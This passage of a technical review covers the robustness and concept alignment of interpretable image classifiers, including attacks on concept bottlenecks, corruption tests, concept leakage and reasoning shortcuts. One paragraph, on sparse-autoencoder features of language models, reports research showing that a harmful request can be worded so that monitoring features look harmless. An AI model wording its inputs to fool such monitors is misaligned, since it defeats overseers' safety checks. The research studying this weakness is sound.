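They added the noise to the latent code z, so the guarantee covers changes to z but not to pixels. At σ = 0.10, the average radius on the birds was 0.103 for the standard network and 0.092 for the bottleneck. For semantic changes, they flipped each concept with a fixed probability and certified a number of flips that would not change the answer. The average on the birds was below 0.01 for both models, so almost no answer was guaranteed to withstand even one flipped concept. On the original ten object classes, the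 two models had nearly identical radii.

The results differed more when the researchers searched for harmful changes instead of drawing them at random. They ran a strong attack through the whole pipeline, including the generator, on pictures that both models had initially classified the same way. When the attack changed the latent code with the larger of two budgets, the bottleneck classified 23.5% of pictures correctly and the standard network 8%. When it changed the generator's concepts, the bottleneck did worse than the standard network, at 41% against 44% with the larger budget and 60.5% against 72% with the smaller.

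Hanwei Zhang and colleagues use this pattern to reconcile the earlier findings, arguing that a bottleneck filters out some smooth variation but also gives an attacker a new target. The pattern is plausible, though it comes from generated images of birds, and they describe the attacks as a stress test rather than a head-to-head comparison. Sinha and colleagues also used a different attack, altering pixels while keeping the answer fixed. The difference between measuring answers and measuring concepts already explains most of the apparent conflict.

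### Attacks aimed at the concept layer

A photograph contains many thousands of pixel values, but a bottleneck may have only a few hundred concepts for an attacker to target, and their names show what each one does. In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, Sridhar (2026) measures how far a model's concept scores have to move before its answer changes. When the last layer is linear, as in the three-concept example, this distance is the total, 1.7, divided by the length of the weight vector, √(2.0² + 1.5² + 3.0²) = 3.9, which comes to 0.44.

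Sridhar's ordinary model, which chose among 15 bird species using 312 concepts, had a similar distance of 0.46. Adding a training penalty for short distances raised it to 14.3 and lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 70.2%. A stronger penalty raised the distance above 4,200 but lowered accuracy to 61.6%. The abstract reports the distance of 4,200 alongside an accuracy loss of about two points, but these figures come from different models.

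Distances in the thousands have little practical meaning, because two lists of 312 scores between 0 and 1 can never be more than 17.7 apart. Attackers also usually control the picture, not the scores. Sridhar proves that moving the scores by a distance d requires a pixel change of at least d/L, where L limits how much the concept layer can amplify a change. In a deep network L can be very large, which makes the guarantee very weak. The penalty may still help, but testing it with pixel attacks on many pictures would give better evidence than measuring distances between scores.

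### Fog, noise and dead pixels

Many systems will encounter bad weather and faulty cameras more often than attackers. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Kexin Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested three bottleneck models on ten kinds of corruption at five severities. Four kinds were common (motion blur, noise, fog and image compression), and the other six imitated faults such as dead pixels, missing scan lines and dirt on the lens. They used the bird photographs and ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and trained the models only on clean pictures.

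All three models start with CLIP, an encoder trained on images and text from the web. It turns a picture into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. A concept layer converts the embedding into concept scores, and a linear layer computes the answer from those scores. The label-free and post-hoc models define their concepts by words and use 4,589 concepts on ImageNet. The third model, DCBM, has 2,048 visual concepts, each made from a cluster of similar image crops.

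At the harshest severity, the corrupted embeddings still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.59 with the clean ones, and 0.72 on average. But the highest-scoring concept changed in 82–91% of ImageNet pictures, depending on the model, and on average fewer than two of the top five concepts stayed the same. Accuracy fell from 70–75% to 27–35%. Noise was the most harmful corruption, reducing accuracy to 5–9%.

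One picture shows how a small disturbance can grow. It is a sulphur-crested cockatoo, which DCBM recognises when the picture is clean:

1. DCBM rescales its 2,048 concept scores so that they add up to 1, which leaves each of them close to 0.0005. On the clean picture, the top concept scores 0.00066.
2. Random dead pixels of medium severity lower this to 0.00058.
3. Before computing the answer, the model standardises every score. It subtracts the concept's average and divides by its usual spread on clean pictures, which here is only 0.00003.
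4. The standardised score therefore drops from +4.4 to +1.6.
5. The concept's contribution to the cockatoo total is its weight times this score, so it shrinks by almost two-thirds. Other concepts shift too, and the model answers "American egret".

Monitoring only the size of the scores would miss this, because they still add up to 1 and their overall relative change stays below 0.1% even at the highest severity. The other two models skip the rescaling in the first step, but their top concepts changed almost as often.

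A cosine similarity of 0.59 is an angle of about 54 degrees, which is a large change, and the top concept can change easily because it has thousands of close competitors. These results therefore don't show that the encoder is robust and the concept layer causes the errors. A fairer comparison is with a linear probe, here a linear classifier that predicts the class directly from the same embeddings, without using concepts. The table gives accuracy on clean pictures and average accuracy over the ten corruptions at medium severity.

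| Classifier | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | Birds, clean | Birds, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 69.8% | 45.1% | 75.8% | 35.1% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 75.5% | 53.2% | 75.1% | 39.7% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 72.0% | 49.7% | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Linear probe | 79.7% | 56.7% | 81.4% | 59.1% |

The linear probe beat every concept model on both clean and corrupted pictures. On ImageNet, it lost 23 points to corruption, about as much as the concept models did, so the concept layer probably added little to the loss. On the bird pictures, it lost 22 points while the concept models lost 27 to 41, which suggests that their concept layers added to the loss. Kexin Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their stage-by-stage measurements are correlational and don't show how much of the loss each stage causes.

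Some concepts changed much more than others. The researchers measured each concept's average change across all corruptions and severities, dropped the least stable concepts, and retrained the last layer on the rest using clean pictures. Accuracy on corrupted pictures rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on the bird dataset. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.5 points, except for one model that lost 1.6. Keeping a random set of the same size never helped, so the gains depended on which concepts were kept.

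In DCBM, the stable concepts tended to come from large, sharp crops of whole objects, and the fragile ones from thin, blurry slivers. The ranking worked about as well when the researchers left one type of corruption out of the measurement, so it doesn't depend on knowing every type in advance. But the improvement is partial. DCBM gained the most on the birds and still ended up more than 14 points behind the linear probe.

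### When a wrong answer comes with good reasons

The model still lists concepts with its answer for the corrupted cockatoo. Because it computes the answer from those concepts, the explanation will support "egret" just as it supported "cockatoo" before. A user who checks only whether the reasons fit the answer will find nothing wrong. Kexin Zhang and colleagues call this a silent failure.

Users have to compare the concepts with the picture to notice the error. Most people could do this for the colour of a crest, but fewer could for the width of a gap in a knee joint. People who rely on a model because they cannot judge the evidence themselves are the least able to catch its mistakes. A standard network can make the same mistake, but it doesn't output concepts that make the answer look better supported. None of these experiments tested users, so they don't show how often such explanations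 mislead people.

The attacks by Sinha and colleagues produce the opposite case, a correct answer with false reasons. In their x-ray example, an attacker raises the score for bone spurs while the arthritis grade stays the same. A doctor would see nothing unusual in the grade, but might read the explanation and prescribe medicine or even surgery for a problem the patient doesn't have.

### Explanations that stay the same

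An obvious remedy is to train for stable explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, made stability a requirement of the design. Their network learns its own concepts hᵢ(x) and a relevance θᵢ(x) for each, and computes

f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x) hᵢ(x)

This is a weighted sum whose weights, the relevances, depend on the input. If they could change freely from one input to the next, the sum would explain very little. Training therefore includes a penalty that makes the relevances behave almost like fixed weights near each input.

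Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure instability at an input x as the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the concepts, ‖θ(x′) − θ(x)‖ / ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖, over all inputs x′ near x. For a picture of a handwritten 7, their network scored 0.01, while six common post-hoc methods, which explain in terms of pixels, scored between 0.91 and 6.23. They found that most such methods give unstable explanations even when the model they explain is robust.

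The measure divides by the change in the concepts, so a network can still score well if its concepts move while its relevances stay fixed. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) showed this by attacking the concepts. A slightly altered image of a 9 produced concept values close to those of a 2, while the relevances hardly changed. Across the test set, the concepts of an altered digit were often closer to those of another class than the concepts of unaltered digits in the same class are to each other.

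Prototype models have a similar weakness. ProtoPNet, the best known, compares parts of a picture with stored parts of training pictures and explains its answer by showing which parts look alike. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) describes attacks that make ProtoPNet give absurd explanations rather than wrong answers, and tests how it is affected by JPEG compression, which is common in ordinary photographs. According to a review, *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023), compression and imperceptible noise can both drastically lower ProtoPNet's similarity scores. Adversarial training and more varied training pictures help, but they reduce accuracy to some extent.

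Robustness also depends on the model's design. The same review reports a test in which ProtoPNet matched transformed pictures to different prototypes, some from the wrong class, while a tree-shaped model called ProtoTree kept the same prototypes and the same path to its answer. But prototypes do not guarantee stable answers. When Hanwei Zhang and colleagues ran a newer prototype model, PixPNet, on their generated birds, it changed its answer more often than a standard network in all four settings. With mild latent noise, PixPNet changed its answer 28.7% of the time and the standard network 24.0%.

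The shape of the concept space can greatly affect how robust a concept bottleneck is. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) places concepts in a curved space instead of the usual flat one. On small photographs with 15 types of corruption, the overlap between the concepts the model predicted before and after corruption stayed above 0.7 even at the harshest severity, about 0.35 higher than for a label-free bottleneck. Stable concepts may still be wrong, though, since a model that predicted the same concepts for every picture would have an overlap of 1.

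### Concepts read from a language model

Sparse autoencoders for language models have the same problem. Their features are an explanation that researchers add afterwards, so they can fail while the language model works normally. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested this on several open language models in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, by changing or adding a single token (a word or piece of a word) in short texts.

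Some of their attacks tried to make a text's active features resemble those of an unrelated text, and others tried to switch particular features on or off. Most types of attack worked. In one example, replacing one token doubled the overlap with the features of an unrelated text. The language model's own activations barely changed, which suggests that the autoencoder amplified a small difference, much as the standardisation step did for the cockatoo.

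Li and colleagues assume that a small edit changes a sentence's meaning only slightly, although adding "not" can reverse it. But the edits probably didn't usually change the meaning that much, because the language model's own activations should then have moved more.

Developers may want to monitor a model for safety through such features, but someone could word a harmful request so that the features look harmless while the model still understands and answers it. Li and colleagues conclude that these features may be unsuitable for monitoring unless researchers find a way to clean them up. The results don't rule out using them to study a model on ordinary texts, where nobody is trying to manipulate the features.

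### When a bottleneck helps

A concept bottleneck can make a network's answers more robust when a disturbance mainly affects details that its concepts ignore. In the generated bird pictures, the number of concepts that changed was a poor predictor of how often the answer flipped, and the change in the bottleneck's own concept scores was a better one. Hanwei Zhang and colleagues explain that the model relies mostly on the concepts that matter for its task, so changing an irrelevant concept has little effect on the answer.

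They also suggest that bottlenecks are especially useful when the classes resemble each other, but class similarity is not a reliable guide to when a bottleneck will help. When they added ten similar classes to the ten everyday objects and applied moderate latent noise, the bottleneck changed its answer on 6.1% of pictures and the standard network on 8.0%. With a different underlying network, the order reversed, with 10.0% for the bottleneck and 6.7% for the standard network. The 200 bird species also resemble each other, and the bottleneck had no advantage there under random changes.

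Adding more concepts isn't a reliable fix either. With 27 concepts for the everyday objects, the bottleneck was very slightly more stable than the standard network when ten concepts changed, and with 36 it was slightly less stable. Rasheed and colleagues also saw accuracy under attack go up and down as they added concepts for their digits. A new concept may be redundant, or it may give a disturbance another way to affect the answer.

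The more dependable benefit of a concept bottleneck is that people can correct its scores, which they cannot do with an ordinary layer. Correction works best when only a few concepts are wrong and a person can see which ones, as when a leaf hides a gull's bill. If heavy noise replaces most of the top concepts, there is far more to correct, and the person may not be able to make out the bird either.

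## When a concept inside a model means what its name says

Correcting a concept score helps only if the score measures the concept it is named after. Researchers have defined this match in two main ways. One definition compares the model's reasoning as a whole with a person's, and the other compares each of the model's variables with a single concept.

### Two routes to one answer

Barbiero and colleagues call a model interpretable to a user if reasoning and then translating gives the same result as translating and then reasoning. To reason first, let the model compute its answer from its own variables, and translate that answer into words. To translate first, put the variables into words, and let the user work out the answer without the model. If m is the model's computation, h the user's reasoning and τ the translation, the condition is

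τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

Their example has pictures of the digits 0 and 1, some of them red, and a model with two inputs and one output:

| Picture | X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 in another colour | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in another colour | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The user translates X₁ as "one", X₂ as "red" and Y as "even". For the picture in the middle row, the model turns (0, 0) into 1, which translates to "even". If the user translates first, they get "not one, not red", conclude that the digit is a 0, and know that 0 is even. The two results agree in all three rows. But the table has no red 1, and a model that classifies a red 1 as even would fail the definition.

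Checking every input directly is infeasible. With only 100 black-or-white pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If the answer depends only on 15 yes-or-no concepts, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 cases to check, and each one covers all the pictures with those concept values. If the model combines the concepts in five groups of three and then combines the five results, and the user understands those results too, 5 × 8 + 32 = 72 cases are enough.

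These savings hold only if the concepts contain everything in the picture that affects the answer and each translation is sound, meaning that the original word and its translation apply to the same objects. The count also assumes yes-or-no values, since a table this short can't cover scores that can be 0.80 or 0.81.

The definition also doesn't specify which translation to use. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model with Latin labels whose "unum" (one) variable is on for zeros and whose "nulla" (zero) variable is on for ones. A user who translates "unum" as "zero" and "nulla" as "one" will always agree with the model, so the model counts as interpretable, although anyone who trusted the Latin would get the concepts backwards.

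We can't detect the swap by watching the model's answers. Rane and colleagues make this argument about AI in *Concept Alignment*, applying a similar point that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made about people. In his example, a linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine argued that nothing in the speaker's behaviour could settle which. To establish what a model's concepts mean, someone has to supply extra information, such as labelled examples of each concept.

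### Turning one knob at a time

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) distinguish three sets of variables: the factors in the world that produce a picture (G), the machine's concepts (M) and the human observer's concepts (H). The observer's concepts can differ from the factors in the world. For example, few people understand the biology that makes an apple look ripe, but most can see that it is red.

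They then imagine a game. The user has one knob for each concept and a display of the machine's variables. If turning the "size" knob moves one variable in a way the user can follow, the user names that variable "size". In the simplest case, the user understands the relevant factors in the world and can change each without affecting the others. The names then transfer if every machine variable that people are supposed to read has the form

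M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j)

Here π(j) picks out the one factor that variable j tracks, μ_j converts that factor into the variable's value, and N_j is independent noise. Two conditions must hold:

1. **No mixing.** While the tracked factor stays fixed, M_j does not change, even if someone changes the other factors.
2. **A monotonic map.** As the tracked factor increases, M_j on average either always rises or always falls.

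This is a precise version of concept alignment. To apply it to a particular person, replace G with that person's concepts H.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the no-mixing condition is equivalent to disentanglement, a property that researchers have often treated as a sign of interpretability. An example shows why it is not enough. The two variables below depend on nothing but the curvature of a bird's bill:

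| Curvature of the bill | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned variable | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Variable that is only disentangled | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The scrambled variable contains just as much information, and a computer could decode it. But a person who sees it fall from 0.7 to 0.3 can't tell from the size or direction of the change that the bill has become more curved.

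The monotonic condition accepts maps that always fall as well as maps that always rise, so a variable named "red wing" could be 0 for red wings and 1 for all others and still meet both conditions. Someone playing the knob game would notice the reversal, but someone who only read the name would not. For the name to match the variable's meaning, the map has to rise. Marconato and colleagues allow developers to tighten this condition for their application.

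Strict separation can also be too strong a requirement. A machine might record a position as a distance and an angle, while a person thinks in left–right and up–down. Each machine variable then mixes two human concepts, but people can learn to follow the pair. The definition therefore extends to blocks of variables that track blocks of concepts. A block that mixed nose shape with sky colour would be much harder to follow. Researchers cannot determine from mathematics alone which mixtures people understand, so they have to test this on users.

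To measure mixing, researchers can hold one factor fixed, vary the others and record how much the variable changes. To check the map, they can test whether larger changes in the factor go with larger changes in the variable. This second test compares only distances, so it would not detect a reversed scale. Both tests are easy on computer-drawn shapes, because researchers can set every factor directly. They can't do this with photographs, so they need detailed labels or an image generator they trust.

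### Position hidden in shape and size

Concept leakage is a failure of the no-mixing condition. Marconato and colleagues explain it with an experiment on sprites, simple white shapes on a black background. A network learns to report each sprite's shape and size from pictures where the sprite is always centred. They then freeze the network and move the sprites around. A second model has to use only the network's shape and size values to tell whether a sprite is closer to the top right corner or the bottom left.

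Shape and size are unrelated to position, so the second model should do no better than guessing. If it does better, the values must contain information about position. The amount of leakage, Λ, is the difference between two averages:

Λ = best average log-probability of the correct label, given the concept values − the same without them

If the two corners are equally common, guessing gives each label a probability of 0.5, and ln 0.5 = −0.69. If the second model always gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, its average log probability is ln 0.8 = −0.22, so Λ is 0.47.

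A positive Λ reveals leakage, but a Λ of zero does not rule it out. Marconato and colleagues argue that it does, using an inequality that runs the other way. Suppose the "shape" value rises as a sprite moves from the top left to the bottom right. If the sprites are spread evenly, the "shape" value does not help to distinguish the top right from the bottom left, so Λ is zero for that task even though the "shape" value still contains information about position.

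Leakage also occurs when the test pictures resemble the training pictures. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models to grade arthritis in knee x-rays through a single concept. A predictor given the true value of that concept had a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Models that learned the concept and the grade together had errors of 0.44 to 0.50. The predicted concept was more useful than the true one, so it must have contained other information about the grade. When the researchers trained the concept and grade predictors independently, the errors were 0.58 to 0.79, much closer to those of the predictor given the true value.

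Joint training rewards the concept layer for passing on extra information. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found this leakage even when the concept layer learned its concepts before the task was introduced. The concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. The images included no 4s or 5s, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no", and a predictor given those values could only guess. When it was given the network's concept scores instead, it was right 69% of the time.

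Mahinpei and colleagues explain how the differences in scores between pictures help to tell odd from even. A concept score depends on how far a picture is from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it also reflects where the picture lies among the others. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the pictures varied, and that direction alone was enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

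The training method determines whether the model can learn to use extra information in the predicted concept scores. Mahinpei and colleagues trained the last part of the model on those scores, so it could learn to use their small differences. In independent training, the last part learns only from the true concept values, so it never learns what those differences indicate. The scores can still contain extra information, but the answer is less likely to depend on it.

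### Why accurate concepts can hide leakage

Concept accuracy usually checks whether a score is on the correct side of a threshold, while leakage can affect exactly where on that side it falls. Consider these invented scores for "hooked bill":

| | Water in the picture | No water |
|---|---|---|
| Hooked bill | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| No hooked bill | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the score classifies all four cases correctly, so the concept is 100% accurate. But the four scores all differ, so a flexible last layer could recover both the bill and the background from the score alone.

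Leakage can improve a model's predictions more when its list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers, x, y and z, and trained a model to predict whether at least two were positive, with concept labels only for the signs of x and y. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A predictor given the true signs of x and y reached 0.875, but the jointly trained model reached 0.999. Its x and y variables matched their own labels with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98, and each also predicted the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75.

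High accuracy doesn't show which part of a picture a concept depends on. Saliency maps by Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that the concept "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, though the researchers acknowledge that such maps can mislead. In the dataset they used, all birds of a species have the same concept labels, so anything that identifies the species also predicts the wing pattern. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) found that concepts can depend on the right parts of a picture if the labels are accurate and the concepts do not always occur together.

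### Detecting leakage and reducing it

Researchers now distinguish two kinds of leakage, both defined by mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ the model's version of it and Y the correct answer. Task leakage occurs when the model's version is more informative about the answer than the true value is, so I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). Inter-concept leakage occurs when the model's version is more informative about some other concept j than the true value is, so I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

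*Measuring What Matters* (2026) estimates both for four designs, with one training run each. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052 for task leakage, and two designs that represent each concept by a list of numbers scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth design scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the picture rather than from its concepts. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the answer depends on the concepts.

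*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two more practical tests for leakage. In one, researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training pictures and retrain the model. If it still answers well, its concept layer must be passing on information that the labels do not contain. The other replaces the model's concept values with the true ones. A drop in accuracy suggests that the model relied on more than the concepts. The paper's new model showed no sign of leakage in these tests, but a label-free bottleneck leaked strongly.

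The simplest remedy is to round each score to "yes" or "no" before the last layer uses it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on artificial data whose concepts were useless for the task. Models with unrounded scores were highly accurate, and rounding reduced their accuracy to about 50%, as it should. But rounding also removes uncertainty that the last layer could use, such as doubt about a half-hidden bill. Where the concepts were ambiguous, averaging many rounded predictions from randomly varied copies of the network recovered some of the lost accuracy.

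Rounding doesn't solve the problem completely, because enough yes-or-no answers can describe an image in detail even if none of them means anything to a person. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced meaningful concepts with random yes-or-no divisions of the images. With 100 such divisions, the true values predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy, and the network's unrounded scores reached 92%.

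*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) explains that the other remedies reflect different views of the cause. Some researchers think the bottleneck is too small to hold everything the answer requires, so they add unlabelled variables to hold the rest. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one for the missing z, it tracked z in only some training runs, and the labelled variables still leaked.

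Others think the concepts are entangled and try to separate them. Removing correlations is not enough. If u is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then u and u² are uncorrelated, although u completely determines u². *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* sets a stricter target, training each variable to contain all the information about its concept and nothing else.

### Leakage on purpose

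Removing all leakage can make a model less accurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compared two models that had labels for only 22 bird concepts. One had to identify birds from those concepts alone, while the other could also use 500 unlabelled variables. They predicted the concepts almost equally well, with AUCs of 93.9% and 93.7%, but the concepts-only model identified 48% of the birds correctly, compared with 73% for the other.

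Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra variables must hold information that the concepts lack, and information that belongs to a concept must stay in the part that people change when they correct that concept. To encourage this, the model also trains on the task with all its concepts set to their true values. With this training, the five most important variables for each species included, on average, 4.3 of the top five from the model that used concepts alone. Without it, the average was 2.0.

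The overlap shows that the two models relied on similar concepts, but not that people can predict the answer from those concepts, since part of the answer comes from unlabelled variables. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that correcting a concept can still do arbitrarily large harm, even if one condition holds exactly and the other almost exactly. The last layer may use the unlabelled variables differently once the concept's value changes.

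Barbiero and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, instead accept task leakage when it is well controlled and the concepts are incomplete, but consider leakage between concepts always undesirable because it damages alignment. This distinction is sensible because users can be told that a separate set of unlabelled variables leaves part of the answer unexplained, whereas the name "hooked bill" is misleading if the concept partly records the presence of water.

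### What aligned concepts leave out

Marconato and colleagues point out that even perfectly aligned concepts do not guarantee understanding, because a user may be inattentive, confused or overwhelmed by the amount of information. Alignment is also separate from faithfulness. An explanation added after training can use concepts exactly as people do and still misdescribe what the network computes.

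Another gap arises when concepts match their targets one by one but the causal connections among them do not. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one variable tracking the temperature of a piece of metal and another tracking its colour. Both are aligned, yet the model has no internal link between them. A person who raises the temperature variable expects the metal to glow, but the colour variable stays the same.

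Concepts are also related by category, since a herring gull is a gull and a gull is a bird. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) compares models with such hierarchies by adding up a model's probabilities for the possible answers at each level. Suppose a model gives a photograph a probability of 0.5 for "herring gull" and 0.4 for "ring-billed gull". The total for "gull" is 0.9, so most of the model's uncertainty is between things that people also consider similar. If the 0.4 had gone to "white van", the total for "gull" would be only 0.5.

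One of their measures, abstraction match, is how much of a model's confusion disappears when its answers are grouped into categories one level broader. Another counts how often the model confuses particular concepts. Most mistakes by a classifier of everyday images did not fit the human categories. The classifier seemed to group things by visual properties such as colour, while people had grouped them by biology or use.

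The method assumes that a model confuses things it represents as similar. It uses only the model's outputs, so its evidence about the concepts inside is indirect. The human hierarchy can also be wrong. Four medical experts who used the method on a set of hospital records found diagnoses whose classification differed from the World Health Organization's. They also found known problems in the organization's hierarchy, some of which it has recently addressed.

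Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, call an explanation aligned if the model builds its prediction directly from it. Alignment in this sense is a strict form of faithfulness, not a match between concepts and their targets. The explanation must be part of the model, lead to the prediction by a simple operation and use only features that people can interpret. Their networks, like the self-explaining networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, add up features with weights that depend on the input. But the features are interpretable from the start (in this paper, pixels) rather than concepts that the network learns.

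The model adds up weighted inputs to produce its answer, and the weights serve as the explanation. Yet one version classified simple shapes accurately while its weights picked out the relevant pixels hardly better than chance. This can happen because many sets of weights give the same total. For example, ten equally bright pixels contribute the same amount whether they belong to the object or are scattered across the background. A version whose network was better suited to images gave much more meaningful weights. Lobet and Chiaromonte therefore test separately whether an explanation highlights what is relevant, whether it stays the same without the surrounding context, and whether the highlighted part alone recovers the prediction.

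### How close the match has to be

A model's concepts don't have to match human concepts perfectly. People communicate well without agreeing exactly on what their words mean, and Marconato and colleagues expect small differences between human and machine concepts to matter little. The match also needs to hold only for the concepts and values that appear in explanations. For example, a model that sorts apples into ripe and unripe must represent "red" correctly, but its explanations may never mention "blue".

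How much mismatch is tolerable depends on what people use the concept for. If the background slightly affects the score for "hooked bill", that may be harmless to someone who wants a rough idea of why the model predicted "gull", but it matters more to someone who uses the score to check that the model doesn't rely on the background.

### The doctor's words and the patient's

Marconato and colleagues note that the word "intraepithelial", meaning confined to the surface layer of a tissue, may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to a patient. Suppose a model recommends one treatment for abnormal cells that are intraepithelial and another for cells that have spread deeper, and the patient knows only the concept "abnormal cells".

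Under both definitions, then, the model is interpretable to the doctor but only partly to the patient. The doctor can translate the model's variables, reason from them and reach the model's recommendation. The patient translates both cases as "abnormal cells". Reasoning from the same words, the patient must reach the same conclusion twice, so at least one conclusion will differ from the model's.

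Barbiero and colleagues note that translation can also work in only one direction. Anyone with the doctor's concepts can work out whether the cells are abnormal, but nobody can recover the depth from "abnormal cells". So it is usually better to build a model with the finer vocabulary and simplify its explanations. The patient may still need to learn a new concept to understand the difference in treatment.

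People can also use the same words for different concepts. Rane and colleagues give the example of young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and believe that the tall glass contains more. A model that shared the child's concept of "more juice" would not share the adult's, so it makes no sense to call a model aligned with "people" in general where their concepts differ.

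Choosing a vocabulary therefore partly means choosing who provides the labels. Labels from crowd workers, online sources or language models may not reflect what a particular radiologist means by "bone spur". Marconato and colleagues suggest training on such general labels first, then adjusting the model with a few labels from its user. This could bring the model's concepts closer to that user's, including any that the user applies wrongly.

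## Why a transparent and accurate model can still learn the wrong concepts

Labeling concepts takes a lot of work because someone has to mark every concept in every training picture. Many developers therefore label only the answers and write down the rule that connects concepts to answers. The resulting model is called neurosymbolic. As in a concept bottleneck model, a network (the concept extractor) predicts the concepts, but the last step is the fixed rule. Anyone can read this rule, and the model's answers may all be right, but its concepts may still not mean what the developers intended.

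*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) uses the term "reasoning shortcuts" for cases where a model classifies every training example correctly using concepts with unintended meanings. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) then develops a general theory of when these shortcuts occur.

### Two lamps

Suppose each picture shows two lamps. Concept A is "left lamp on", concept B is "right lamp on", and the answer is A XOR B, which is 1 if exactly one lamp is on. The developers give the model this rule and the right answer for every picture, and the model has to learn A and B during training.

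An extractor that sees both lamps together can output any pair of values for each kind of picture. The answer is right whenever the output pair leads to the same answer as the true pair:

| True values (A, B) | Answer | Outputs that give this answer |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |

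With two choices in each of four rows, 2⁴ = 16 extractors get every answer right, but only one is the intended one. One of the others outputs (0, 0) whenever the lamps match and (0, 1) whenever they differ. It computes the answer inside the network and stores it under the name "right lamp on". More training pictures would not help, because the table already covers every combination.

The developers could crop the picture and have the network read each lamp separately. The network must then give different outputs for "on" and "off", because switching one lamp always changes the correct answer. It can therefore read each lamp only correctly or inverted. Inverting one lamp's reading makes every answer wrong, but inverting both leaves every answer unchanged, since XOR depends only on whether the lamps differ. Two possibilities remain, the intended one and the one with both concepts inverted.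 *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reasoning shortcuts, gives the same counts of 16 and two for pairs of handwritten bits.

Suppose someone adds a single concept label, "A = 1", to a picture in which only the left lamp is on. If the network reads the lamps separately, this label is enough to identify the intended extractor, because it rules out an inverted left reader and therefore an inverted right one. If the network reads them together, the label settles only one of the table's four rows, and 2³ = 8 possible extractors remain. Identifying the intended one then takes a label for A in all four rows, but none for B, because A and the answer together determine B.

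### Using the concepts again

The inverted concepts do no harm as long as the model only computes XOR. Suppose an engineer reuses them for a second task, a warning that should appear when both lamps are on (A AND B):

| True values | Inverted output | XOR computed from it | Correct warning | Warning computed from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 (right) | 0 | 1 (wrong) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 (right) | 0 | 0 (right) |
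| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 (right) | 0 | 0 (right) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 (right) | 1 | 0 (wrong) |

The model never gives a warning when it should, and it gives one whenever both lamps are off. If the four cases are equally common, the model goes from always being right to being wrong half the time, even though both rules are correct.

Marconato and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. A self-driving car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. An extractor that classifies pedestrians as red lights will always make the car stop correctly. If engineers reuse it in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

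The explanations are wrong, since the stated reason for stopping is a red light when there is only a pedestrian. Formal verification doesn't catch the mistake. An engineer could prove that the car stops whenever its "pedestrian" concept is active, but the proof would not cover pedestrians that the model classifies as red lights.

### Counting the shortcuts

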